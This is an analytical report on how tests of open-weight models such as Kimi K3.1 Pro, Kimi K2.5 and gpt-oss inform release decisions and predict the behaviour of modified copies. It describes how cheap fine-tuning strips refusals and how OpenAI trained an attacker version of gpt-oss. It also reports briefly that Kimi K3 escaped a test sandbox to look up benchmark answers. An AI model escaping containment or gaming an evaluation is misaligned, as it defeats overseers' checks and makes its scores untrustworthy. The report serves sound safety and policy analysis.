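AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), a Reuters report, says that Moonshot aims to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot says K3.1 Pro meets this standard because closed models released at least three months earlier still outperform it. The company believes that open models also help defenders, for example by letting more organisations check old software that nobody reviews, and that cyber capabilities should spread gradually.

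This standard is permissive, and it rises whenever a closed developer releases a stronger model. Özcan and colleagues made the same objection to OpenAI's reasoning about gpt-oss. The standard also treats a closed model and an open one of equal ability as equally dangerous, although only the closed one stays under its developer's control. The three-month wait gives defenders some time to prepare, but only half of the roughly six months that CAISI and AISI had measured for earlier models.

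Outsiders can test the released weights freely, but they can't repeat the comparison that supports Moonshot's claim because they don't have the unfiltered version, the exploit test or the training data. They have to trust that the two versions differed only in the filter and that Moonshot tested the closed models fairly.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs its own tests of AI models, had scores for K3.1 Pro before the weights came out. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports them next to K3's.

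| Test | Run by | K3 | K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit development | Moonshot | 33.3% | 81.0% (90.5% unfiltered) |
| CyberGym-E2E-AA (security) | Artificial Analysis | 58% | 95% |
| Cyber Index (security) | Artificial Analysis | 41% | 64% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding agents) | Artificial Analysis | 13% | 67% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | Artificial Analysis | 59% | 61% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | Artificial Analysis | 47% | 52% |

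The outside scores support Moonshot's admission that K3.1 Pro is much better at hacking than K3, but they give less support to its account of how the model compares with rivals. On Moonshot's test, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash beats K3.1 Pro by about five points, so by that measure K3.1 Pro would add little to the danger from open-weight models. On the Cyber Index, K3.1 Pro leads a version of V4.1-Flash by 64% to 57%, so estimates of the release's marginal risk depend on which test is used.

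### Did the assessment of K3 influence its successor?

The evidence that the evaluations influenced Moonshot is mostly timing. In July, two governments reported publicly that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attacking networks, and three months later Moonshot announced that it had removed hacking material from the next model. Moonshot also judged its model by the same test of success as the institutes, arbitrary code execution, and likewise compared it with the best closed models. Much of the field does the same, so this overlap is weak evidence of influence.

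The change does not fit the institutes' July assessment well, since they found the model's hacking ability reassuring and its refusals worrying. A company responding to those findings would most naturally have worked on refusals. Moonshot instead reduced the ability, citing its own observation that hacking skill was growing with post-training. A developer unaware of the assessment could have seen the same trend and made the same decision.

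China's draft export controls are an alternative explanation. In the week before the launch, according to AsiaOne, the government proposed to ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malware and to restrict tools that use AI to find vulnerabilities. The draft cites danger to critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems. It was still open for public comment when K3.1 Pro came out.

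The published draft came too late to have caused the filtering, because Moonshot had to choose its data before mid-training and reinforcement learning, and it had finished both by the time it launched the model. But the company may have anticipated regulation. On 8 July, before K3 was released, Shen (2026) reported that analysts expected a regulatory response in China. One of them, Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego, thought that China might decide, as the United States had, that the most capable models were too dangerous to release, especially in open form. If Moonshot shared this expectation, it had good reason to show restraint early.

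It is less clear whether the filter would satisfy the draft rules. Moonshot promotes K3.1 Pro to organisations for finding weaknesses in their own software, which sounds much like the vulnerability discovery the draft would restrict. The final text will determine whether publishing the weights of a general-purpose model counts as exporting such a tool. The friendly article in People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, at least suggests the authorities did not object to this release.

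Moonshot had other reasons to be careful. In July, the White House accused it of using banned Nvidia chips. Constantin writes that K3 drew scrutiny in August for escaping a test sandbox, which was supposed to be sealed, to look up a benchmark's answers online. That same month, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the risk of misuse, which made it harder for Moonshot, a competitor, to say nothing about that risk.

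The sandbox incident happened during an evaluation, after K3's weights were released. If it was what worried Moonshot, then testing a released model did affect the next one, although not through the July assessment. The public evidence isn't enough to separate these causes, and several probably worked together. The July assessment may have added to the general pressure on Moonshot, but it would be wrong to cite K3.1 Pro as a case where government testers got a developer to change course.

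### What K3's results would have predicted

A reader of the July assessment could safely have expected K3's successor to be better at hacking than K3, but the size of the improvement was much harder to foresee. The share of tasks solved on Moonshot's test more than doubled in three months. K3's results on ExploitBench, where it beat GLM-5.2 by eight points but built no complete exploit, might have suggested steady, moderate progress.

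Another company's model was the better guide to K3.1 Pro. By the end of August, it was public knowledge that Z.ai had more than doubled its ExploitBench score between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 solely through further training of the same base model. K3.1 Pro repeated the pattern. Its gains were largest on tasks that require many steps, such as those in Terminal-Bench, and smallest on single questions, as would be expected from heavy reinforcement learning on practical tasks.

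K3's own results also contained a hint about its successor. K3 was strong in general but weak at hacking, and The Decoder suggested that distillation, or training on another model's answers, might be the reason. The US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable to train K3. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Claude's answers would contain few examples of hacking. If that explanation is correct, K3's weakness was a gap in its training data rather than a limit on what it could learn, and the gap would close once Moonshot trained the model on tasks of its own. The jump to K3.1 Pro is consistent with this, but also with K3 having had little post-training. In August, testers with the weights could have trained K3 on a few security tasks and measured how fast it improved. They would have learned more about the successor this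 way than from another score for K3 as released.

The filter made less difference to the forecast than might be expected. Someone who learned in September that Moonshot was stripping out hacking data would probably have predicted a small rise, or even a fall, and been badly wrong. A forecaster who correctly predicted the effect of the extra training but knew nothing of the filter would have missed by less than ten points. K3's demonstrated abilities also held as a lower bound for its successor, even though Moonshot was trying to hold the ability back.

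However, Moonshot could have filtered more heavily, cut the training on practical coding, or kept the weights to itself, and evaluators could not have told from K3's scores which it would do. They can estimate what capabilities a model's base will support, but how much of that the developer releases depends on the company, its competitors and its government.

Decisions of this kind also make it hard to tell afterwards whether a forecast was good. The 90.5% figure lets a forecaster compare a prediction with what the training would have produced and treat the filter separately. Without that figure, an outsider would have seen only a rise from 33.3% to 81.0% and could not have known that the filter had any effect. Maier suggests asking other developers, open and closed, to publish the same comparison. For forecasting, the most helpful addition would be the number of tasks.

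## Kimi K2.5: what tests of a released model show about modified copies

Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by training its own earlier model further. Once a model's weights are public, other people can do the same, and with Kimi K2.5 they did so quickly. Moonshot released K2.5 in January 2026 under a modified MIT licence, according to the European Open Source AI Index. By 19 March, the American company Cursor was selling a coding model built on it. Outside researchers published a safety evaluation of K2.5 in April, the same month Moonshot released its successor, Kimi K2.6. The evaluation came too late to inform the release of the best-known derivative, so its value depends on how much people could learn from it about other copies, existing and future.

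### The evaluation of April 2026

*An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* tested the model for help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, hacking, unwanted behaviour, political censorship and bias. The evaluators compared K2.5 with two closed models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. K2.5 showed similar ability in subjects that serve both legitimate research and weapons work, but it refused far fewer weapons-related requests. It was competitive on hacking tasks, though not at the frontier in finding and exploiting flaws on its own. Cheap further training removed most of its refusals and left its abilities intact.

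The comparison of refusals therefore applies only to K2.5 as Moonshot published it, while the comparison of abilities also applies to copies with their refusals removed. Of these results, K2.5's shortfall in hacking is the least reliable guide to how modified copies will behave, because further training can eliminate the shortfall, as it did between K3 and K3.1 Pro.

### Why ability carries over better than refusals

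Call the released model *m*, and let *D* be the set of all copies that people can obtain, including *m* itself. Write a(d) for the ability of a copy *d*, and r(d) for the share of harmful requests it refuses. Then, over every *d* in *D*,

max a(d) ≥ a(m) and min r(d) ≤ r(m).

Someone who wants to misuse an open-weight model can choose between the published version and any available modified copy. The published version remains an option as long as anyone keeps the file, so testing it gives a minimum for the capability available to that person and a maximum for the refusals they would face. Modification can add skill and remove safeguards, and either change makes the test result understate the risk.

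The two inequalities don't guarantee that any single copy combines high ability with weak refusals. If removing the refusals also damaged the model, the danger would be smaller than the two results together suggest. The K2.5 evaluators' repeat measurement of abilities after the refusals were removed is therefore their most useful work for anyone worried about modified copies.

The order of training also helps a model keep its abilities when its refusals are removed. Developers add refusals late, with far less data than the first stage uses, so removing them need not damage what the model already knows. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous ability more in larger models. The refusal score of a large model like K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters, is therefore a worse guide to its modified copies than a small model's score is.

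### A derivative that beat its base

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI agents, presented Composer 2 as its own work when it launched the model in March. According to VentureBeat, an outside developer routed Cursor's network traffic through a local server within hours and found a Kimi model name in it. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) instead credits Moonshot's employees with the discovery. Cursor has since confirmed that it built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. Its co-founder Aman Sanger called leaving out the Kimi base "a miss", and its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company chose K2.5 over GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2.

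Cursor continued K2.5's pretraining on a large dataset of mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks in simulated sessions of its editor. It tested K2.5 and the resulting model on three benchmarks. CursorBench uses tasks from the sessions of Cursor's engineers, Terminal-Bench uses command-line tasks, and SWE-bench Multilingual uses software bugs in several programming languages. Cursor's *Composer* page gives later scores for Composer 2.5, which uses the same K2.5 checkpoint and came out in May, according to Chowdhry's *Cursor* (2026).

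| Benchmark | K2.5, tested by Cursor | K2.5, Moonshot's own figure | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0% | none given | 61.3% | not comparable (harder version) |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3% | 50.8% | 61.7% | 69.3% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1% | 73.0% | 73.7% | 79.8% |

Composer 2 beat its base on all three benchmarks, but the size of the gain depends heavily on the test. The 25-point rise on CursorBench is the least convincing, because Cursor wrote the benchmark and trained Composer 2 with the same tools it used for testing, while K2.5 had not been trained with them. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the gain is nearly nine points against Cursor's own measurement of K2.5 but less than one point against Moonshot's, and Cursor calls the two models similar on this test. Terminal-Bench gives the firmest evidence, with a gain of 11 to 14 points depending on which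 figure for K2.5 is used. The later version, Composer 2.5, has some outside confirmation. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Artificial Analysis ranked it third on its index of coding agents.

So by March, K2.5's February scores understated what could be done with its weights. But Composer 2 was expensive to make. A Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the computing behind it came from the base model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). That means Cursor added about three times as much computing as it inherited. For Composer 2.5, Cursor says its own share was 85%, or nearly six times what it inherited. The more training a company adds, the less we can learn about the result by testing the original. Few criminals could pay for training on that scale, but many could afford the cheap training that removed K2.5's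 refusals.

The specialisation may also have weakened the model's other abilities. Sanger said that Composer 2, trained only on code, "won't be able to write poems". Cursor's published scores cover only programming, so they don't show whether the model kept K2.5's knowledge of biology or its tendency to refuse certain requests.

One detail in Cursor's report matters for anyone who wants to predict derivatives from a base. Some researchers think that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do now and then. If so, evaluators could estimate a derivative's score without training anything, by giving the base model many attempts and counting the tasks it solves at least once. A model that solves a task with probability *p* on each try solves it at least once in *K* tries with probability

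1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

With p at 5% and K at 32, that comes to 81%. A task that the model almost always fails in a single attempt may therefore become routine after a little training. However, Cursor found that its training raised the share of tasks solved at least once as well as the average score, so the model had also learned to solve tasks that repeated attempts would not have solved before. Repeated attempts cost little and give a better minimum estimate of what a modified copy can do than a single attempt, but a well-funded developer can train a copy to exceed that estimate.

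### What happens to ordinary copies

Composer is unusual because most derivatives come from hobbyists and small companies with narrow aims, and many are worse than the model they started from. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) tested 14 public models from two small families, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, on 15 benchmarks. The benchmarks measured whether models refused harmful requests, refused to help with hacking, and answered harmless questions, as well as their general ability. Twelve of the models were variants, which Han and Takahashi compared with the developers' own instruction-tuned versions.

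All twelve variants lost general ability, by between 0.6 and 17 points, with an average loss of about nine points in each family. This is consistent with the idea that ability carries over better than refusals do, because the original's ability sets a minimum for the best available copy, not for every copy. The original is still available even if a careless fine-tune loses some of its ability. But a business that adopts such a fine-tune would have to test that copy to learn how able it is, because the original's published scores overstate its ability.

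The safety results were much less uniform. On average, Llama variants scored 4.9 points lower than the original on harmful requests and 4.8 points lower on hacking requests. But one of the eight Llama variants was the base model from before instruction training, so it isn't derived from the instruction-tuned version. Without it, the average losses shrink to 3.1 and 0.6 points, and a single fine-tune accounts for most of the 3.1-point loss. In the Qwen family, the average score on harmful requests rose slightly. One Qwen variant refused harmful requests much more reliably than its parent, but it also did 30 points worse on harmless ones, so it had become more likely to refuse requests in general.

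Labels were also a poor guide to safety. A Llama copy whose maker had set out to remove its refusals scored only two points lower than the original on harmful requests. The tested models are far smaller than K2.5, and Han and Takahashi hand-picked well-documented ones, so their averages don't describe derivatives in general. But the results are good evidence that you can't infer a copy's safety from its name or its parent's score.

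A damaged model can also look safe because it no longer produces anything useful. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) argues this in its title and plots how harmful fine-tuned models' answers are against how plausible they are as text. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) had a related problem in its comparison of nine models. Small ordinary models gave unsafe answers to between 6% and 22% of requests, and two small models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning did so for 54% to 58%. A third reasoning model, VibeThinker-3B, had a rate of only 15% to 18%, but it had returned a recorded answer to only 64% of requests in one set and 82% in the other, and a missing answer isn't a refusal. The same study compared twelve variants of one family, OLMo 3, and found the lowest unsafe rate in the ordinary instruction-tuned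 version.

Even testing the right copy may reveal little about the next copy made the same way. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that harmfulness scores varied among five models trained in nearly the same way. It also reports that GPT-4o-mini, a closed model that customers can fine-tune through OpenAI's service, began to produce occasional threats and sexual insults after fine-tuning on a common dataset. The fine-tuned model still refused most of the harmful requests, so a test that counted only refusals would have missed the change.

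Refusal results may predict a developer's next model better than they predict modified copies of the current one. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) audited 21 open-weight models and found that tendencies to refuse or comply were stable within families across generations and sizes. This is probably because a developer keeps using much the same late-stage training, whereas outsiders who modify the model have different data and aims. The audit's results also varied considerably with the benchmark and with the model used to judge answers, so the pattern is not reliable enough to plan around.

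### How copies spread

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps 1.86 million models on Hugging Face into family trees. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 recorded derivatives over five generations. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model, most of them compressed versions. The other 128 all descend from just two of those eighteen, both fine-tunes. An evaluator with time for three tests would learn more about that family by testing IBM's model and those two fine-tunes than by testing three derivatives picked at random.

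*Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) counts 3.02 million recorded parent-child links in a July 2025 snapshot of about as many models. However, most use seems to involve models close to the originals. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that only 7% of downloads went to models modified two or more times.

Laufer and colleagues borrow their method from genetics, treating each model's descriptive tags as its DNA. Two fine-tunes of the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent, which suggests that people tend to change models in the same direction. Licences drifted from restrictive to permissive, sometimes against the parent's terms, and documentation got shorter. Because the study compared how people describe their models and did not test behaviour, fine-tunes with matching tags could still differ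 in what they refuse.

The security company 10a Labs counted 3,471 models whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards, all published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026 (*Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 2026). It also counted 8,164 compressed repackagings, about 2.4 for each original. Producers released about 89 modified models a month until November 2025, when a new tool automated most of the work, and about 338 a month afterwards. K2.5 appeared two months into the faster period, but it is too large for the home computers that most of these models are made for. Two fifths of the modified models had between three and eight billion parameters.

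Three accounts published just over half of the repackaged copies. One of them, which had published 936 copies, is no longer on Hugging Face. 10a Labs argues that removing a source does little because others have already mirrored it. That is plausible, but the firm collected its data before the account disappeared, so its counts can't show how many of the 936 remain available elsewhere. The concentration of copies in a few accounts suggests that platforms could slow the spread more by acting on large repackagers than by pursuing over a thousand producers.

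These counts are rough because an AI classifier sorted the candidates without human checking, and the search left out anything private and the Chinese hosting site ModelScope. Copies advertised as having no safeguards also don't always comply with unsafe requests. An earlier study by Sokhansanj, which 10a Labs cites, covered 8,608 uncensored models and found that they complied with 74% of such requests. 10a Labs also found 1,643 public applications built on uncensored models and classified a quarter as openly malicious. The rest could be used for either malicious or legitimate purposes.

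### Tracing copies to their source

A warning about K2.5 helps users of a derivative model only if they know the model was built on K2.5. Developers who bought Composer 2 at launch didn't know this, and some of them presumably had rules about Chinese models.

One proposal is for developers to mark a model before release. They can train in a fingerprint, such as an odd answer to a secret question, and later put the question to a suspected copy. They can also watermark the model, so that its word choices follow a faint statistical pattern or its weights carry a hidden mark. Without any such preparation, investigators can compare a suspected copy's weights with those of known models to infer which one it came from. Tse and colleagues accept that people can defeat these methods with some effort, and that marks are harder to sustain in open weights than in models offered only through an interface.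 They still see value in making anonymous misuse harder.

Comparing weights only works when the suspected copy's weights are available. Composer 2 runs only on Cursor's service, and it was identified as a Kimi K2.5 derivative from a name left in network traffic. It is unclear whether a fingerprint would have survived Cursor's training, because nobody has published a test on a derivative with that much extra training.

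Knowing which model a copy was made from isn't enough to predict how the copy will behave, either. Han and Takahashi measured how far each variant's internal representation of refusal had moved from the original's. The distance varied widely within each family, and some variants that had hardly moved still did much worse than the original across the four areas. An organisation can use provenance to decide which earlier warnings to check, but someone still has to test the copy for them.

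Researchers already monitor public repositories, which is cheaper. They collect the tags in which uploaders name a parent model and assemble them into a searchable map. But uploaders write the tags themselves, and one who wants to avoid attention can leave the parent out. A third of the models that Laufer and colleagues studied had no documentation page, and 10a Labs could not determine the original model for 6% of its entries. Tse and colleagues also suggest sharing incident reports between companies and watching for abuse of comparable closed models, on the theory that criminals will try similar things with the open ones. These measures would reveal kinds of misuse, but not who is running which copy.

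### Tests to add when derivatives are the concern

Tse and colleagues point out that prompting the published model and scoring its answers gives only a lower bound on its worst-case behaviour. They say that testing copies modified as outsiders might modify them gives tighter upper bounds, but "better estimates" would be more accurate, because a richer team can always train for longer, as Cursor did. The changes they list include fine-tuning, compression and merging with other models, and no evaluator can try every combination on every release.

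The first addition should be to repeat the tests of dangerous ability on a copy with its refusals removed, as the K2.5 evaluators did. This is more useful than showing again that refusals can be removed, because they nearly always can. The second is to train a copy on the ability in question and see how fast it improves, as OpenAI did before it released gpt-oss. For K3.1 Pro, such a test could show whether filtering hacking data out of training still makes any difference after someone trains the model on similar data.

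To test for accidental damage, the evaluator instead fine-tunes several copies on ordinary, harmless data and checks whether they still refuse harmful requests, answer harmless questions and make sense. One copy isn't enough, because the five near-identical models varied so much. The evaluator should also check compressed versions, since many of the copies people download are compressed. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers repeat the affected tests whenever the training data, training method, architecture, tools or form of release changes materially. Outsiders could apply the same rule to any derivative that becomes popular.

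Tse and colleagues give no costs for any of this, but AISI's costs for GLM-5.2 give a rough idea for a large model. A full attempt at the simulated company network "The Last Ones" cost $46. Ten attempts each with the original and four modified copies would cost $2,300, compared with $460 for the original alone. Staff time and training the copies would be extra. Removing refusals is cheap, but a serious attempt to add skill could cost more than all the testing. An evaluator on a fixed budget can set training spending at what a plausible attacker could afford and publish the figure, so that readers know which modified copies the result covers.

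Organisations that adopt a derivative can sometimes repair it. Han and Takahashi extracted a correction from each developer's original model and applied it to the variants without retraining them. It raised the Llama variants' score on harmful requests by about 8.5 points, more than they had lost on average, with little effect on general ability or on answers to harmless questions. The Qwen variants also improved, but with larger side effects. Extracting the correction took one or two minutes on a single graphics processor for these small models. The correction does not stop people who want to remove a model's refusals, but it would suit the many businesses that download a fine-tuned model without ever learning how its maker changed it.

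## gpt-oss: earlier open-weight models as the basis for a release decision

The tests of Kimi K2.5 were mainly useful to people dealing with copies of that model. In August 2025, OpenAI used tests of released models to decide whether to publish one of its own. It made a version of the unreleased gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as it could through training, then compared that version with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. OpenAI concluded that the release would add little to what people could already download, and published gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on 5 August.

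### Building the attacker's version

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe their study at OpenAI in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They object to the usual practice of reporting how often an open-weight model refuses harmful requests, because a determined attacker will change the model first. They therefore played the attacker themselves. They assumed an attacker who has skilled staff, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but can't train a comparable model from scratch.

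Lack of skill, more than lack of money, probably stops this attacker from training a model from scratch. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 per hour, that is about $4 million, which the imagined attacker could afford. The attacker would still lack the data, know-how and earlier experiments behind that run.

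The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for answering harmful requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, and it still answered graduate-level science questions about as well as before. The researchers then trained one version for biology and another for hacking.

The researchers trained the biology version to search the web while it reasoned, and trained it on public and private sets of biology questions. In early tests, the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they had OpenAI's closed model o3 insert errors into protocols from the internet and trained gpt-oss to spot them. They trained the hacking version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a program to retrieve a hidden string. It could also browse the web, but the researchers blocked sites that gave away the solutions.

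### What the extra training achieved

The main comparison was with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below "High" capability. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The researchers also tested the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Biology test | Task | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
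|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on know-how that is rarely written down | 80% | One point higher | Similar to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published protocols | 54% | Lower | Slightly above R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Lower | Within the margin of error of all three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Lower | Clearly above all three |

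The fine-tuned model beat the expert score only on Gryphon Free Response. Its one-point lead over o3 on Tacit Knowledge is doubtful, since the model card ranks o3 first on that test and Zhang reports a 1.2-point lead for o3. The study used a near-final version of gpt-oss, which may explain the difference. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, helped run four further tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than R1-0528 with web browsing.

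Hacking ability improved much less. On professional-level challenges, the specialised version scored three points below o3, and its gain over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. No model got through any of five simulated networks unaided. Wallace and colleagues attributed most failures to general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, mishandling tools and giving up on promising approaches. They thought further training would do little to fix these because gpt-oss had already had a lot of general training. But a year later, heavier training on practical tasks made Kimi K3.1 Pro much better at long, many-step work. The small gain in 2025 is therefore weak evidence about how much fine-tuning can improve other models' hacking.

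The researchers also estimated how much an attacker could gain by retrying. The usual formula for solving a task at least once in *k* attempts, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, treats the attempts as independent. In practice, a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the researchers replaced the exponent *k* with *k* raised to a power α, which they fitted to the results. When α is below 1, each extra attempt helps less than an independent attempt would. On this estimate, gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker looking for flaws in downloaded code might be able to make that many attempts, but making them on a live network would probably attract attention.

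These results are not a true worst case, despite the paper's title. The hacking exercises included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and the programs around the model were basic. OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology out of the original training data and roughly halved several other biology datasets, and the researchers did not try putting this material back. But they found that gpt-oss was about as good at biology as o4-mini, a closed model whose biology data OpenAI had not halved, so the halving seems to have made little difference.

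### How other companies' models entered the decision

OpenAI's decision drew on two findings. Its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss stayed below the High capability threshold in biology and hacking even after the extra training. OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. For hacking, it compared gpt-oss only with o3, not with models from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba.

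The biology baseline changed during the study. OpenAI began with R1-0528 as the main open-weight comparison, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better than it. Then Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2. OpenAI tested both and found them competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. These releases reduced the risk that gpt-oss appeared to add, even though gpt-oss itself was no safer.

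The comparison treated the models unequally, mostly in ways that favored caution. OpenAI did not fine-tune the other companies' models and, in most tests, did not let them browse the web. An attacker could do both, so the study probably understated what people could already do with those models and therefore overstated what gpt-oss would add.

However, gpt-oss-120b is easier to run because it is smaller. It fits on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, whereas K2.5, a later model in the Kimi K2 line, has more than eight times as many parameters. If two models have equal biology scores, the one that far more people can run and retrain is more dangerous. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that ease of use could matter, but they based their estimate on test scores alone.

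The conclusion also depends on which version of gpt-oss is compared. On most tests, some other open-weight model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss as released, without browsing. The fine-tuned version was generally the most capable open-weight model in the study, which makes the added risk look larger. It is also the more relevant version for estimating misuse, because an attacker could build something like it.

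### The argument from marginal risk

OpenAI's comparison with other open-weight models was an estimate of marginal risk, the risk that a release adds. Let *S* be everything people can already use, and H(S) the harm to expect from its misuse. The marginal risk of releasing a model *m* is then

H(S ∪ {m}) − H(S).

If attackers always choose the best tool available, and *m* is no better than the best tool in *S*, the difference is zero. If OpenAI had withheld gpt-oss, attackers would still have had Kimi K2 and been about as well equipped as before, while researchers and businesses would have gone without a useful model.

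The argument is stronger when the baseline models are open-weight, because they stay in *S* permanently. Wallace and colleagues gave marginal risk more weight than OpenAI had for earlier releases, reasoning that a developer can do little after publishing weights.

Attackers don't all use the best tool, and no tool is best at everything. OpenAI found that no open-weight model consistently led in biology, so a new model that leads on even one important step adds to what attackers can do. Developers also have to agree on what belongs in *S*, and Zhang notes that a shared baseline is often hard to establish. For example, OpenAI could have measured gpt-oss against R1-0528 alone, R1-0528 with browsing, or all three open-weight models, and the added risk would have been different each time.

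### How small additions accumulate

Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 40% on a test of dangerous biology, and every company may publish a model that scores up to five points higher than the best one already released. If five companies publish in turn, the top score could reach 65% without any of them breaking the rule.

| Release | Score | Added to the previous best | Added since the start |
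|---|---|---|---|
| First | 43% | 3 points | 3 points |
| Second | 46% | 3 points | 6 points |
| Third | 49% | 3 points | 9 points |
| Fourth | 52% | 3 points | 12 points |
| Fifth | 55% | 3 points | 15 points |

All five companies obey the rule, but together they add 15 points. If the test were ProtocolQA, the best open-weight model would have gone from well below the expert score of 54% to just above it. A single company that proposed the whole jump would have broken the rule. If cᵢ is the score after release *i*, the individual additions always sum to the total change:

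(c₁ − c₀) + (c₂ − c₁) + … + (cₙ − cₙ₋₁) = cₙ − c₀.

The rule limits each bracket on the left but not the total on the right.

Measurement error makes the problem worse. OpenAI's version of ProtocolQA has 108 questions. If two models score around 50% and their results are independent, the difference between them has a margin of error of about 13 points. Each company in the example could honestly report no statistically significant increase over the previous model, even though the total rise of 15 points would be significant. Comparing the models question by question would narrow the margin, but probably not enough to detect every three-point step.

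Someone who favors judging releases by marginal risk could answer that the fifth company's choice is still right, since withholding its model would keep the best score only three points lower. That is true of all five companies. Each makes a defensible decision, but the combined result is one that perhaps none of them would have approved in advance. If a sixth company would have published a similar model soon afterwards, withholding the fifth model would only delay the increase, though a few months' delay would give defenders more time to prepare.

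Özcan and colleagues object to OpenAI's reasoning about gpt-oss because of this problem. Their objection applies to the comparison with other open-weight models, but not to the finding that gpt-oss was below the High threshold. Wallace and colleagues raise the same concern, warning that a series of releases could "progressively push the frontier to high or critical levels" without any single large step. They advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

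### Fixed reference dates and absolute limits

A company can stop the baseline from rising by comparing every release with what was available on the same date. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its main policy on severe risks, defines High for biology and chemistry by how much a model helps a novice compared with "tools available in 2021". In the example, the fifth company would have to account for all 15 points, no matter who had added the first 12. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, keeps the same date.

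The drawback of a fixed 2021 baseline is that it becomes outdated. Once several open-weight models exceed the limit, every comparable model will fail the test, even those that give attackers nothing new. A company that then withholds its model makes a real sacrifice for little benefit. A developer therefore needs to compare its model with the fixed baseline to see how far the danger has grown, and with current models to see how much one company can still affect it.

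An absolute limit goes further by requiring a response once a model reaches a certain level of ability. The Preparedness Framework requires a High model to have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before OpenAI deploys it. Its examples of safeguards against malicious users are robust refusals, monitoring and restricting access to trusted people. None of these holds once the weights are public, so in practice the limit would seem to rule out open release of a High model. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace, and called for new ways to stop users from training models for harmful tasks.

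An absolute limit works only if outsiders know where it is. On Tacit Knowledge, every model OpenAI tested beat 63%, the 80th percentile of individual experts, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%. The same scores can therefore look like a pass or a failure, depending on which threshold is the limit.

METR (2025), a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the methods of the gpt-oss study before release and asked OpenAI for clear criteria. OpenAI first replied that it made a holistic judgement, and later that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, which it did not share. The missing criteria mattered because o3 was already close to High, having beaten the expert score on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA. If gpt-oss was only slightly weaker than o3, the margin of safety was therefore unknown and possibly small.

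METR's review improved the study. OpenAI adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, including extra training data on faulty protocols. However, OpenAI limited the review to changes it could make within 14 working days, and did not ask METR whether to release the model.

### When a rival releases a dangerous model first

The Preparedness Framework also says that OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. (Critical is the level above High.) OpenAI must first judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. OpenAI's public summary, *Our updated Preparedness Framework*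 (2025), shortens this to "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this line when the framework came out.

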